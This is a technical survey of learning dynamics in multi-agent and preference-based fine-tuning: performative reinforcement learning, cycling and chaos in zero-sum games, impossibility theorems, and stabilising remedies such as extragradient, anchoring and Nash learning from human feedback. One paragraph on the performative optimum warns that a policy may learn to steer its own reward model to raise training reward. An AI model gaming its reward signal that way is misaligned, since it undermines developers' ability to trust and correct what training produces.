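Farina and Perdomo prove that if several learners each have low regret, the mixture of their joint histories is stable, however many learners there are and however strongly they affect one another. The mixture keeps models from the same round together, so the policy from round 40 is paired with the judge from round 40. The guarantee does not cover a policy and judge drawn from different rounds, and their separate averages need not form a Nash equilibrium. They also prove a similar result for environments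 with memory, which are closer to a reward model that keeps training. That result guarantees only that no fixed model would have done better on the data the run produced.

### Policies that change their environment

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) extends the supervised prediction setting to sequences of actions. In its framework, the deployed policy changes both the rewards and the *transition probabilities*, which describe how likely each action is to lead to each next state. Only the rewards matter for a language model that writes one answer to one prompt, but transitions also change when an agent holds a long conversation or works with other agents, because its partners reply differently once they have adapted to it.

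The paper's smallest example has one state and two actions. If the policy chooses *a* with probability $\theta$, the reward is $\tfrac12 - \varepsilon\theta$ for *a* and $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon\theta$ for *b*. Always choosing *b* is stable and gets an average reward of 0.5 per step. But with $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a policy that chooses *a* a quarter of the time gets 0.45 for *a* and 0.55 for *b*, an average of 0.525. It does better because choosing the worse action raises the reward for the better one. Retraining on the current rewards would remove this behaviour at once, since *b* always has the higher reward.

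Mandal and colleagues add a quadratic penalty of strength $\lambda$ on how often the policy visits each state and takes each action. They prove that retraining then converges to a stable policy if $\lambda$ is large enough relative to the environment's sensitivity. But the required $\lambda$ is impractically large. With ten states, a discount factor of 0.9, fixed transitions and rewards that move by 0.01 per unit change in behaviour, the theorem requires $\lambda$ above roughly 76,000.

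Their experiments needed far less. In a small grid world, one agent steered a shared character. Other agents could override its moves at a penalty, and they adapted to its policy after every round. With $\lambda = 1$, retraining failed to converge when the other agents reacted very sharply, switching almost entirely to whichever action looked slightly better. When they reacted more gently, retraining converged once $\lambda$ was large enough, and converged faster as $\lambda$ grew. When the first agent took gradient steps instead, small steps converged and large ones diverged, as in the two-parameter loop with $ab = -4$.

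The work above finds stable policies, whereas *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) gives the first algorithm that provably reaches an optimal one in polynomial time. The ordinary policy gradient omits how the environment reacts to a change in policy. The algorithm includes this reaction without needing a model of it. It shifts the policy slightly in a random direction and then in the opposite one, lets the environment respond to each shift, and compares the total rewards. Repeating this gives an estimate of the full gradient, which a standard constrained optimiser then follows.

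A method like this could get stuck at a poor local solution, but Chen and Huang rule that out when an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for staying random, is strong enough to dominate the environment's shifts. In that case, any point where the full gradient offers no improvement is optimal. They also assume that the environment reacts smoothly, that every state comes up reasonably often, and that the policy is a table with one entry for each state and action. A language model is far from meeting the last condition. The environment must also respond in full each time the method nudges the policy, so if the environment is a retrained reward model, every nudge would mean another retraining.

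It is also unclear whether developers should want the performative optimum in that loop. This optimum maximizes the training reward after the reward model has changed in response to the policy, so the optimal policy may be one that steers the reward model, harmlessly or not. The full gradient includes a term that rewards such steering when it raises the training reward. Plain retraining omits that term, though it can still end at a bad policy.

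## Why do two learners sometimes chase each other in circles?

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins a point from the opponent if the coins agree and loses one if they differ. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to show heads half the time. If the matcher starts to favour heads, the opponent shifts to tails, the matcher follows, and the opponent shifts back to heads. The same kind of chase occurs in rock-paper-scissors.

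### The spiral in the game xy

Let $x$ be the matcher's probability of heads minus one half, and $y$ the same for the opponent. The matcher's average winnings are $4xy$. Dropping the factor of 4 and the limits on $x$ and $y$ leaves the simplest continuous version of the game. The payoff is $xy$, one player adjusts $x$ to raise it, and the other adjusts $y$ to lower it. The equilibrium is $x = y = 0$. If both players take a gradient step of size $\eta$ at the same time, then

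$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\, y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t - \eta\, x_t .$$

Squaring and adding the two equations cancels the cross terms, so each step multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by exactly $1 + \eta^2$. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) uses this game to explain why training is unstable when one network produces fake images and another learns to detect them.

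With $\eta = 0.1$, each step multiplies the players' distance from the equilibrium by $\sqrt{1.01}$, or about 1.005. Starting from $(1, 0)$, the players move to $(1, -0.1)$ and then $(0.99, -0.2)$. After 100 steps they are 64% further away than at the start. Each step is at right angles to the line from the players' position to the equilibrium, so it ends slightly outside the circle they were on.

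Smaller steps only slow the outward drift. At $\eta = 0.1$, a full lap takes 63 steps and ends 37% further out, so the distance doubles in about 139 steps. At $\eta = 0.01$, a lap takes 628 steps and ends 3% further out, and doubling takes about 13,900 steps. A schedule of shrinking steps can halt the drift, but it can't bring the players closer to the equilibrium, because the factor $1 + \eta^2$ is never below one. The game lacks the inward pull that let the two-parameter loop with $ab = -4$ settle under small steps, because the best direction for $x$ depends only on the sign of $y$.

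The order of the updates also matters. If the second player responds to the new $x$ instead of the old one, the quantity $x^2 + \eta xy + y^2$ stays constant, which confines the players to an ellipse. At $\eta = 0.1$, starting from $(1, 0)$, their distance from equilibrium stays between about 0.98 and 1.03. Gidel and colleagues prove that these alternating updates remain bounded but do not converge.

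### Recurrence, drift and chaos

Ordinary human preferences can produce games with this circular structure. Suppose three raters rank responses A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority's preferences form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (2025) treats preference-based fine-tuning as a zero-sum game because population preferences can form such cycles.

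*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) shows that circling is typical of a large family of learning methods called *follow the regularised leader*. Each player keeps a running total of what each action would have earned, then plays the mixture of actions that maximises total score minus a regularisation term, which usually favours spreading probability over many actions. If that term is based on entropy, the method is *multiplicative weights*, in which an action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total score. The regularisation resembles a KL penalty, but its relative effect shrinks as the scores accumulate. A KL penalty with a fixed $\tau$ keeps pulling the policy towards the reference policy throughout training, which can stop the circling.

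Their theorem applies to two-player zero-sum games with an *interior* equilibrium, in which both players use every action with positive probability. It also assumes continuous time, the limit of infinitely small steps. Under these conditions, almost every run returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often, even if the players use different regularisers.

The proof combines two facts. The first is that a certain quantity stays constant throughout the run. For multiplicative weights, this quantity is the sum of the KL divergences from the equilibrium strategies to the current ones. In matching pennies, where $p$ and $q$ are the players' probabilities of heads, this means that $p(1-p)\,q(1-q)$ never changes. If $p = 0.8$ and $q = 0.5$, the product is 0.04, so when $p$ later passes through 0.5, $q$ must be either 0.2 or 0.8. The players therefore can't reach the equilibrium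 or move far from it.

Second, the motion preserves volume in the space of score differences. How fast a player's scores change depends on the opponent's strategy, not on the player's own scores, so a set of starting points can change shape but can't shrink to a point. Poincaré's recurrence theorem states that a bounded motion that preserves volume keeps returning close to where it began.

If the game has no interior equilibrium, the players gradually abandon the actions that appear in no equilibrium, then circle among the rest. They are sure to converge only if there is a single equilibrium in which each player uses one action. Games with no interior equilibrium are closer to language models, where almost every possible string is a bad response. Training would soon remove the bad responses, and any circling would be among a few competitive styles.

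The finite steps used in real training turn the closed loops into outward spirals. *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2018) proves that multiplicative weights moves away from interior equilibria and towards the boundary, where some actions have probability zero. The result extends to other regularisers and to players with different or decreasing step sizes.

Near the equilibrium of matching pennies, the drift is the same as in the game $xy$. Let $u$ and $v$ be the matcher's and the opponent's log-odds of heads, and let $q$ be the opponent's probability of heads. One round of multiplicative weights changes $u$ by $\eta$ times the matcher's advantage from playing heads over tails. That advantage is $2(2q - 1)$, which is approximately $v$ when $v$ is small. Similarly, $v$ changes by approximately $-\eta u$ when $u$ is small, so a step of 0.1 again increases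 the distance from equilibrium by about 64% in 100 rounds.

The drift persists even when players sample their actions, which makes play noisy. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) shows that if a game has an interior equilibrium with rational probabilities, then once play leaves any region of strategies that stays clear of the boundary, the expected time to return is infinite. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) proves a related result, that in almost all zero-sum games multiplicative weights does not stay within a reasonable range of the equilibrium. Classical rock-paper-scissors is one of the exceptions to that theorem, but the 2018 drift result covers it.

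The learners' path can also be unpredictable. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, simulated rock-paper-scissors with the continuous-time form of multiplicative weights. A tie gave one player a reward of $\epsilon$ and the other $-\epsilon$, which keeps the game zero-sum and leaves the equilibrium at one third for each move. With $\epsilon = 0$, the motion was regular. With $\epsilon = 0.25$, three of the five starting points with reported measurements gave *chaos*, meaning that tiny differences between two runs grow exponentially, and with $\epsilon = 0.5$, four did.

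At the fastest growth rates, 0.049 and 0.062 per unit of time, the gap between two nearly identical runs doubled about every 14 and 11 units. Starting points that lead to regular play lie so close to those that lead to chaotic play that nobody can tell in advance which kind a given run will be. Sato and colleagues also made the game non-zero-sum by having ties pay −0.1 to one player and 0.05 to the other. Play then approached a cycle of almost pure rock, paper and scissors, staying longer at each move each time through the cycle.

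These theorems and simulations concern players who adjust a short list of probabilities directly, using the exact average payoff or a sampled opponent's move. In a neural network, one update changes the probabilities of many responses at once, so the conserved quantity and the preserved volume may not carry over. The theorems show that good learning rules can circle even without noise or errors in the reward, but experiments are needed to find out whether language models trained against each other do.

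### Average play and the final policy

Circling is compatible with the classical theorem about zero-sum games often summarised as "no-regret learners converge to equilibrium", because the theorem is about the players' average strategies, not their current ones. Let $V$ be the first player's average payoff over a run, and let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the two players' average regrets. Payoffs are linear in each player's probabilities, so a fixed strategy's average payoff over the run equals its payoff against the opponent's average strategy. By the definition of regret, the first player can therefore get at most $V + r_1$ against that average. By the same argument, the opponent can't hold the first player's average strategy below $V - r_2$. Together, the two players could therefore gain at most $r_1 + r_2$ by deviating from their average strategies, and this sum goes to zero as the run gets longer.

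This argument works only for zero-sum games, because it uses one number $V$ for both sides. In other games, the only guarantee is that the record of joint play approaches a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, a distribution over combinations of actions from which no player would gain by committing to one fixed action. Mertikopoulos and colleagues point out that this guarantee is weak, because such an equilibrium can consist entirely of actions that are worse than some alternative no matter what the other players do.

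In a run of matching pennies that cycles through $p = 0.8$, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.5, the average is 0.5, which no opponent can exploit. But if the developers stop training at 0.8 and ship that policy, an opponent who always shows tails will win 0.6 points per round on average.

The players' average strategies can converge even when their play drifts outwards. In *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, Bailey and Piliouras (2019) study gradient descent with a fixed step size in two-action zero-sum games with a unique interior equilibrium. The players' accumulated scores move outwards by a roughly constant amount per lap, and the number of steps in a lap is proportional to how far out the scores are, so $T$ steps contain only about $\sqrt{T}$ laps. Each lap adds a limited amount of regret, so the average regret falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ and the average strategies converge to the exact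 equilibrium. Eventually, at least one player is using a pure strategy in every round, but the averages still converge because the players divide their time between extreme strategies in the right proportions.

Averaging fails in the game $xy$ with simultaneous steps because $x$ and $y$ are unbounded, so the spiral can grow without limit, whereas probabilities stay between 0 and 1. At $\eta = 0.1$ and a starting distance of 1 from equilibrium, the average pair is within 0.2 of equilibrium after 200 steps, but about 1.4 away after 1,000 and over 100 away after 2,000. Gidel and colleagues show that with alternating updates, the average converges to equilibrium even without bounds.

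*On the $O(1/T)$ Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (2025) extends the result on alternating updates to strategies that are probabilities. The error of the average falls in proportion to $1/T$ if the game has an interior equilibrium and the step size is small enough. For matching pennies, the step size can be at most 0.25. The largest allowed step is proportional to the smallest probability in the equilibrium, so a game whose equilibrium uses some action once in a thousand rounds would require steps hundreds of times smaller than matching pennies does.

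Other recent theorems guarantee convergence of the last iterate, even when the learners do not communicate and each observes only the payoffs of the actions it takes. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with $\tilde{O}\!\left(T^{-1/4}\right)$ Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (2026) builds on a method that Cai and colleagues published in 2025. The method runs an ordinary no-regret algorithm in the background but plays a strategy close to the running average of that algorithm's outputs, so the last iterate is nearly the same as the average. The error shrinks in proportion to $T^{-1/4}$, apart from logarithmic factors, so halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds, compared with four times as many at the usual average-iterate rate of $T^{-1/2}$.

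*The Harder Path* (2026) distinguishes last-iterate convergence from *output convergence*, a weaker property that requires an algorithm to be able to report a near-equilibrium strategy but lets it play anything along the way. Output convergence is enough for developers who only need a good final model, but last-iterate convergence matters if the policies interact with users or produce training data during the run.

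### Averaging weights is not averaging policies

The theorems about averages apply to averaged strategies, which means averaging probabilities. Averaging the weights of several checkpoints is much easier, but it generally gives a different policy.

Suppose a model's only weight, $w$, is its log-odds of choosing response A over response B. Two checkpoints have weights of 8 and −2, so they choose A 99.97% and 12% of the time. The average policy chooses A 56% of the time. The average weight is 3, and a model with that weight chooses A 95% of the time.

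In networks with several layers, averaging the weights can differ even more from averaging the policies. If the log-odds are the product of two weights, the checkpoints $(2, 2)$ and $(-2, -2)$ are the same policy and choose A with probability 0.98. Averaging their weights gives $(0, 0)$, which chooses A half the time. Weight averaging approximates policy averaging well when the checkpoints are so close together that the policy changes almost linearly between them. But checkpoints spread over a whole cycle can be far apart, and an average over a short window covers only part of the cycle.

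As with the stable mixtures described earlier, playing the average policy exactly means drawing a stored checkpoint at random and using it to write the whole response. Averaging the checkpoints' next-word probabilities at every word gives a different policy. Suppose responses are two words long, and one checkpoint always writes "A" while the other always writes "B", regardless of the preceding word. Their mixture writes "A A" half the time and "B B" the other half, but a model that averages their probabilities word by word also writes "A B" and "B A", each a quarter of the time, which neither checkpoint would ever write. Training a new network to imitate responses sampled from the mixture avoids having to keep every checkpoint, but the copy will be only approximate.

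### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Theorists have also asked whether any learning rule is sure to reach a Nash equilibrium in games that aren't zero-sum. *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) considers uncoupled rules, in which a player can adjust its strategy based on everyone's current strategy and its own payoffs, but not the other players' payoffs. Most multi-agent fine-tuning is uncoupled because each model trains on its own reward.

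"Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium" proves that no smooth, deterministic, continuous-time learning rule converges to equilibrium in every game if it is uncoupled, meaning that each player's adjustments don't depend on the other players' payoffs. The proof assumes that the rule corrects small disturbances near the equilibrium at a definite rate. The result holds even if every game has exactly one equilibrium and all the games have payoffs close to those of a single game. In one of the paper's examples, three players in a ring each have two actions and try to choose differently from the next player. At the equilibrium, each player chooses each action half the time.

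A small change in the third player's payoffs shifts only the first player's equilibrium probability, say from 0.50 to 0.52. A convergent rule must leave the first player at rest at 0.52 in the altered game. Because the first player's own payoffs are the same in both games and an uncoupled rule can't use the third player's, the rule must also leave the first player at rest at 0.52 in the original game, as long as the other two are at 0.50. So when only the first player is away from equilibrium, the rule doesn't move that player back, and the same holds for the other two. A stable equilibrium requires the growth rates of small disturbances to all be negative, but they can't be, because they add up to the sum of the players' self-corrections, which is zero.

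The theorem doesn't rule out convergence in a particular game or a special class of games. Zero-sum games are exempt because a player's own payoffs reveal the opponent's. The theorem also permits uncoupled rules that converge to correlated equilibria, or that stay close to a Nash equilibrium most of the time. Hart and Mas-Colell show in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* that players who experiment at random and remember the last two periods can reach a pure equilibrium whenever one exists. These procedures are forms of search, though, and random search over a language model's possible responses would be far too slow.

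Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, drop the restriction to uncoupled rules, so players may know everything about the game, but they set strict conditions for convergence. Every equilibrium must be a resting point, and some continuous function of the players' strategies must decrease steadily everywhere else and take a single value on each connected set of equilibria. The paper gives a game with three actions per player for which no deterministic rule meets these conditions.

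The equilibria of this game form a closed loop. Any loop in the space of all strategies can shrink to a point because the space has no holes. A rule that met the conditions would carry the whole space, without tearing it, into a thin band around the loop of equilibria. No rule can do this, because the band has a hole in the middle and the loop cannot shrink to a point inside it. The game is *degenerate*, meaning it relies on exact coincidences among payoffs that almost no game has. A second version of the theorem covers approximate equilibria and applies to a range of games without such coincidences, but only if every approximate equilibrium must also be a resting point. Neither version covers rules that use randomness.

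Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) narrow the impossibility further in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* by describing two families of rules that converge in all non-degenerate games. Rules in the simpler family pick an equilibrium and move straight towards it, which requires solving the game before the first step. They prove that computing even one step efficiently would imply P = PPAD for this family and NP = RP for the other, and most complexity theorists think both equalities are false. The obstacle in these games is therefore the computation needed to find a direction that works. They also conjecture that any efficiently computable rule that always reaches equilibrium would imply P = PPAD, but this remains open.

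### Games in which simple learning settles

Simple learning does settle in *potential games*, a class that Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley described in 1996. In these games, there is one function $\Phi$ of everyone's strategies such that, whenever a single player changes strategy, that player's payoff changes by exactly as much as $\Phi$ does. In a team with one reward, $\Phi$ is the reward. If each member's objective also subtracts a KL penalty on its own drift, the game still has a potential, which is the shared reward minus all the penalties. This is exact if each penalty depends only on that member's own policy, but only approximate if other members' messages change the prompts on which the drift is measured.

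If players change actions one at a time, and only when the change improves their own payoff, then $\Phi$ rises with every change, so no combination of actions can occur twice. With finitely many combinations, the process must stop. It stops where no player can gain by changing actions alone, which is a Nash equilibrium.

The guarantee can fail if the players move at the same time. Suppose two team-mates earn a reward only when they use the same file format, and one starts with JSON while the other starts with XML. If both switch each time to match the other, they swap formats forever and never earn the reward. If only one switches, their formats match immediately.

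Simultaneous moves are safe if the steps are small enough, because each player's gradient is one part of the gradient of $\Phi$, so the group climbs a single function. But the largest safe step can shrink as the group grows. Suppose $N$ team-mates each contribute an amount $x_i$, and all lose $\tfrac12(x_1 + \dots + x_N - 1)^2$. A simultaneous gradient step of size $\eta$ multiplies the error in the total by $1 - N\eta$. At $\eta = 0.3$, the size of the error halves each round with five team-mates but doubles with ten, and its sign alternates in both cases. The team-mates overshoot because each one corrects for the whole error.

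Even when the process settles, it can settle at a poor equilibrium. If matching on JSON gives a reward of 1 and matching on XML gives 2, two team-mates who both use JSON will keep using it, since switching alone would give a reward of 0.

Many fine-tuning loops are neither zero-sum nor potential games. Under the *R-Zero* rule, for example, the proposer's and solver's interests align only on hard questions, so a run that starts with hard questions may improve steadily at first, but those interests may later diverge.

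## Which changes to the updates stop the circling?

In the game $xy$, simultaneous steps of size 0.1 increase the players' distance from equilibrium by about 0.5% each time. Small changes to the update rule make this distance shrink instead, but they require more computation or memory, or reduce accuracy.

### Looking ahead

In the *extragradient* method, which dates from 1976, each player takes a tentative step, computes the gradient at the position the players would then reach, and goes back to make the real step with that gradient:

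$$x_{t+1/2} = x_t + \eta\, y_t, \qquad y_{t+1/2} = y_t - \eta\, x_t,$$
$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\, y_{t+1/2}, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t - \eta\, x_{t+1/2}.$$

The tentative step from $(1, 0)$ leads to $(1, -0.1)$. The first player's gradient there is −0.1 instead of zero, so the real step ends at $(0.99, -0.1)$, just inside the circle on which the players started. Substituting the first line into the second gives $x_{t+1} = (1-\eta^2)\,x_t + \eta\, y_t$, and similarly for $y$. The look-ahead therefore keeps the rotation and adds an inward pull of $\eta^2$. Each step multiplies the squared distance by $1 - \eta^2 + \eta^4$. At $\eta = 0.1$, the distance shrinks by a factor of 0.995 per step and falls to 61% of its starting value after 100 steps, whereas the plain updates would raise it to 164%.

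Extragradient needs two gradients for each update, which for a language model means two rounds of sampling and scoring. With the same 100 gradients, it makes only 50 updates and reduces the distance to 78% of its starting value.

The *optimistic* method avoids the second gradient by assuming that the opponent will keep moving as it just did. The first player's update is $x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\,(2y_t - y_{t-1})$, and the second player's has the same form. In the game $xy$ this also reduces the distance to 61% of its starting value after 100 steps, and the only extra requirement is storing the previous gradient. However, both methods depend on a small correction, which may be smaller than the sampling error in a gradient when training is noisy.

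### A pull towards an anchor

The second remedy adds a pull of strength $\alpha$ towards a fixed point $(a, b)$, the *anchor*:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\,[\,y_t - \alpha(x_t - a)\,], \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t - \eta\,[\,x_t + \alpha(y_t - b)\,].$$

If the anchor is at the equilibrium and $\alpha = 0.1$, a step of 0.1 from $(1, 0)$ again leads to $(0.99, -0.1)$. This rule and extragradient are identical in this game whenever $\alpha = \eta$, so the distance again falls to 61% of its starting value after 100 steps. If the pull is too weak for the step size, it only slows the outward drift. With steps of 0.1, this happens when the pull is below about 0.05.

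In fine-tuning, the reference policy is the anchor, and the KL penalty pulls the policy toward it. Unlike extragradient, anchoring needs only one gradient per step, but it biases the solution unless the anchor is at the equilibrium. With the anchor at $(1, 0)$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the players settle at about $(0.01, -0.10)$. The anchor holds $x$ slightly above zero, and the second player responds by lowering $y$. The players stop moving where each one's pull toward the anchor balances its incentive in the game.

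With a stronger pull, the updates settle faster but further from the equilibrium. At $\alpha = 1$, the distance to the resting point is multiplied by 0.906 at each step, so it falls a hundredfold in about 46 steps, compared with more than 900 at $\alpha = 0.1$. But the resting point is $(0.5, -0.5)$, 0.71 from the true equilibrium.

Moving the anchor removes the bias. Once the players have settled at $(0.5, -0.5)$, that point becomes the new anchor and training continues. They settle next at $(0, -0.5)$, then at $(-0.25, -0.25)$, and each move of the anchor multiplies their distance to the equilibrium by 0.71. With $\alpha = 0.1$, each move multiplies it by 0.1, but the players need many more steps to settle between moves.

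The anchor can also trail the players continuously. If $\alpha = 1$ and the anchor moves 1% of the way to the current position after every step, the distance eventually shrinks by 0.5% per step, and no bias remains. This requires a second copy of the model, in addition to the original reference if developers keep that too.

### Unequal speeds and past opponents

Letting one learner update much faster than the other, known as *timescale separation*, doesn't stop the circling in the game $xy$. If the players use steps of 0.1 and 0.01, they still spiral outwards, as fast as they would if both used steps of 0.032.

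Making one learner faster can stop the circling if the slow learner's objective is well behaved once the fast learner has responded. Suppose the first player raises the payoff $x^2 + 2xy + \tfrac12 y^2$ and the second lowers it. With $y$ fixed at zero, the first player gains by moving away from zero in either direction. But the second player's best response to any $x$ is $y = -2x$, which makes the payoff $-x^2$, and this is highest at zero. If both players take steps of 0.01, the second responds too slowly and their distance from zero grows by about 0.5% per step. If the second player's step is 0.1 instead, the distance shrinks by about 4% per step. If the first player takes the larger step, the distance grows by about 18% per step, so developers have to know which learner should be fast.

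Timescale separation also requires two separate learners. In self-play, a policy trains against itself, so its opponent changes exactly as fast as it does. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) say in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that their single-speed setting is harder to analyse than the unequal step sizes used in earlier work.

Another approach is to train against a pool of past opponents. In the oldest version, *fictitious play* (1951), each player chooses a best response to the uniform mixture of the opponent's past moves. In zero-sum games, as with no-regret learners, only the players' averages are guaranteed to converge to equilibrium. In matching pennies, if both players start with heads and repeat their last move when heads and tails are equally good, the matcher shows heads for 3 rounds, tails for 10, heads for 18 and tails for 26. The share of heads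 in all the matcher's moves so far is 23%, 68% and 37% at the ends of the last three runs. That share approaches one half, but the matcher's current policy is always pure.

With gradient steps, a pool can make the current policy less stable. In the game $xy$, if each player takes steps of 0.1 against the average of all the opponent's past positions, after 100 steps the players are 14 times as far from equilibrium as at the start, much further than under the plain updates. The average lags behind the opponent's current position, so each player reacts to an outdated position. Optimistic updates instead extrapolate ahead. A pool therefore suits developers who can deploy the mixture, or who mainly want to stop a policy from forgetting how to handle old opponents. They must also pay to store the checkpoints and generate text from them.

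### Preferences without a best answer

These remedies matter for preference fine-tuning because majority preferences can be cyclic, as in the earlier example with three raters. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) describes three groups of raters who are indifferent between most responses. Group 1 always prefers B to A, group 2 always prefers A to C, and group 3 always prefers C to B. If the groups make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population, B beats A in 65% of comparisons, A beats C in 67.5%, and C beats B in 67.5%.

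Giving each response a single score cannot reproduce this cycle, because B would have to score above A, A above C, and C above B. A reward model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison ranks the responses by their average results, which are 51% for A, 50% for C and 49% for B. A policy trained on those scores without a penalty always writes A, even though B beats A 65% of the time. If group 1 were slightly larger than the other two instead of slightly smaller, the trained policy would always write B.

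Munos and colleagues instead train a *preference model*, which takes two responses and estimates the probability $\mathcal{P}(y \succ y')$ that a random rater prefers the first. The score of a policy $\pi$ against another policy $\pi'$ is its win rate, $\mathcal{P}(\pi \succ \pi')$. The game is constant-sum, and an equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against every other policy. In the example, the equilibrium policy writes A 35% of the time, B 35% and C 30%. A small change in group sizes changes these percentages only slightly.

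Munos and colleagues also point out that a reward model depends on which policy generated its training data, because it scores each response relative to the others in that data. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, a preference model doesn't have this dependence, so it doesn't need to change as the policy changes. The reward target still moves, however, because a response's win rate depends on the current opponent.

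### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos and colleagues add a KL penalty of strength $\tau$ for both players, which gives the game exactly one equilibrium. By the contraction argument from the theory of retraining, repeated best responses are sure to converge if $\tau$ is above 0.5, because a change in the opponent's policy changes any response's win rate by at most half as much. For weaker penalties the paper offers an algorithm called *Nash-MD*. In each round, it first averages the log-probabilities of the current and reference policies, with weights $1 - \eta\tau$ and $\eta\tau$. It then takes a step of multiplicative weights from this mixture, $\pi_t^{\text{mix}}$, using the mixture as the opponent too:

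$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_t^{\text{mix}}(y)\; e^{\,\eta\, \mathcal{P}(y \,\succ\, \pi_t^{\text{mix}})}.$$

This is an anchored update, except that the opponent is also pulled towards the anchor. The last iterate converges to the penalised equilibrium, and after $T$ rounds its KL divergence from that equilibrium is at most $8/(\tau^2(T+1))$. At $\tau = 0.5$ the divergence is at most 0.01 after about 3,200 rounds, and at $\tau = 0.1$ after about 80,000. The theorem applies to policies that are lists of probabilities, updated with exact win rates.

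The penalised equilibrium can be far from the original one. Suppose each response in the cycle beats the next two-thirds of the time, so the original equilibrium writes each response a third of the time. Suppose also that the reference policy writes A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each. At $\tau = 0.1$, the penalised equilibrium writes A 63% of the time, B 30% and C 7%. A policy that always writes B would beat it 59% of the time, only slightly less than the 62% it would win against the reference policy. Replacing the reference policy with this equilibrium and solving the game again gives 36%, 54% and 10%, and the best response to that policy wins only 54% of the time.

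The paper's experiment trained models to summarise text and used PaLM 2 Large, a Google model, to compare their outputs. In the practical version of Nash-MD, the opponent is a mixture of the current model and the unchanging starting model, with a fixed weight on the starting model. A weight of zero is plain self-play, and a weight of one is training against the starting model alone. The model trained with a weight of 0.125 won 59% of comparisons with the model trained by plain self-play. Other weights gave uneven results, with win rates of 50% at 0.25, 55% at 0.375 and 31% at 0.75.

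The model trained only against the starting model beat it 94% of the time but beat the self-play model just 21% of the time. A high win rate over a weak starting model is therefore poor evidence that a policy is near equilibrium, although many later papers mainly report win rates of this kind.

Munos and colleagues also tried a less resource-intensive substitute for an opponent pool, a model whose weights are a moving average of past weights. The final policies from two runs against such averages won 44% and 36% of comparisons with plain self-play. All the methods shared one set of hyperparameters, and the researchers said the experiment was meant to illustrate the approach, not to rank the methods.

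### Methods aimed at the final policy

In *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) use a moving anchor. For a fixed anchor, they rely on an earlier theorem that the distance to the penalised equilibrium shrinks geometrically if the step size is small enough relative to the strength of the pull toward the anchor. They then prove that if each penalised equilibrium becomes the next anchor, the sequence converges to an equilibrium of the original game. *COMAL* (2024) proves last-iterate convergence for a similar scheme that moves the anchor whenever no more progress is possible in the current penalised game.

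The theory behind magnetic preference optimisation requires the opponent to keep adapting until the penalised game is solved, but the practical version freezes the opponent during each round of training. One frozen copy of the policy serves as both anchor and opponent, and the developers replace it with the current policy after a fixed number of steps. If the training within a round ran to completion, the round would amount to one large step of multiplicative weights, the rule whose last iterate drifts outwards.

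Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, combine a fixed anchor with a look-ahead. A trial step moves the policy's *logits* $\theta$, which are its log-probabilities up to a constant, a fraction $\eta\tau$ of the way towards the best response to the current policy. The algorithm then computes the best response to the trial policy, returns to the original logits, and moves them towards that response instead. With exact win rates, the KL divergence from the penalised equilibrium is multiplied by $1 - \eta\tau$ at each update. Noisy estimates leave this rate unchanged but add a constant error.

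The rate is slower for language models, because the theorem requires $\eta$ to be at most about $1/(2N)$, where $N$ is the number of possible responses. With three responses and $\tau = 0.1$, the divergence can fall by about 1.4% per update. With a million responses, halving it would take about 14 million updates, and a language model has far more possible responses than that. The algorithm also requires sampling responses uniformly, which the researchers approximate by sampling from the policy at a high temperature.

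Tiapkin and colleagues analyse the network's parameters instead of a list of probabilities. They prove that plain self-play converges if the penalty is strong enough relative to properties of the network, under assumptions that rule out poor local solutions. They leave open whether this condition is necessary for convergence or only for their proof. Their remedy, *Nash Prox*, keeps the reference policy as one anchor and adds a second that trails the current policy, as in the example with the 1% anchor. The second anchor makes the condition unnecessary and leaves the equilibrium unchanged.

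In tests on synthetic preference games with cycles, using small networks and 25 random seeds, Nash Prox came closer to the equilibrium than the alternatives. The look-ahead of Zhou and colleagues did not stabilise training in these tests, despite its guarantee for lists of probabilities.

*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) shows that a simple anchored update converges geometrically, even with no limit on step size, when a measure of the preference's structure is below one. Such a condition makes sense because if every comparison depended only on the difference between two scores, the best response would be the same against every opponent, so the target would not move.

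When the penalty is weak (small $\tau$), a policy may also fail to try the responses it needs to learn about. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the inefficiency of standard iterative methods can grow exponentially in $1/\tau$. If it grew as $e^{1/\tau}$, lowering $\tau$ from 0.5 to 0.1 would multiply it by about 3,000. The paper adds deliberate exploration to remove this dependence. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies the same equilibrium approach to image generators.

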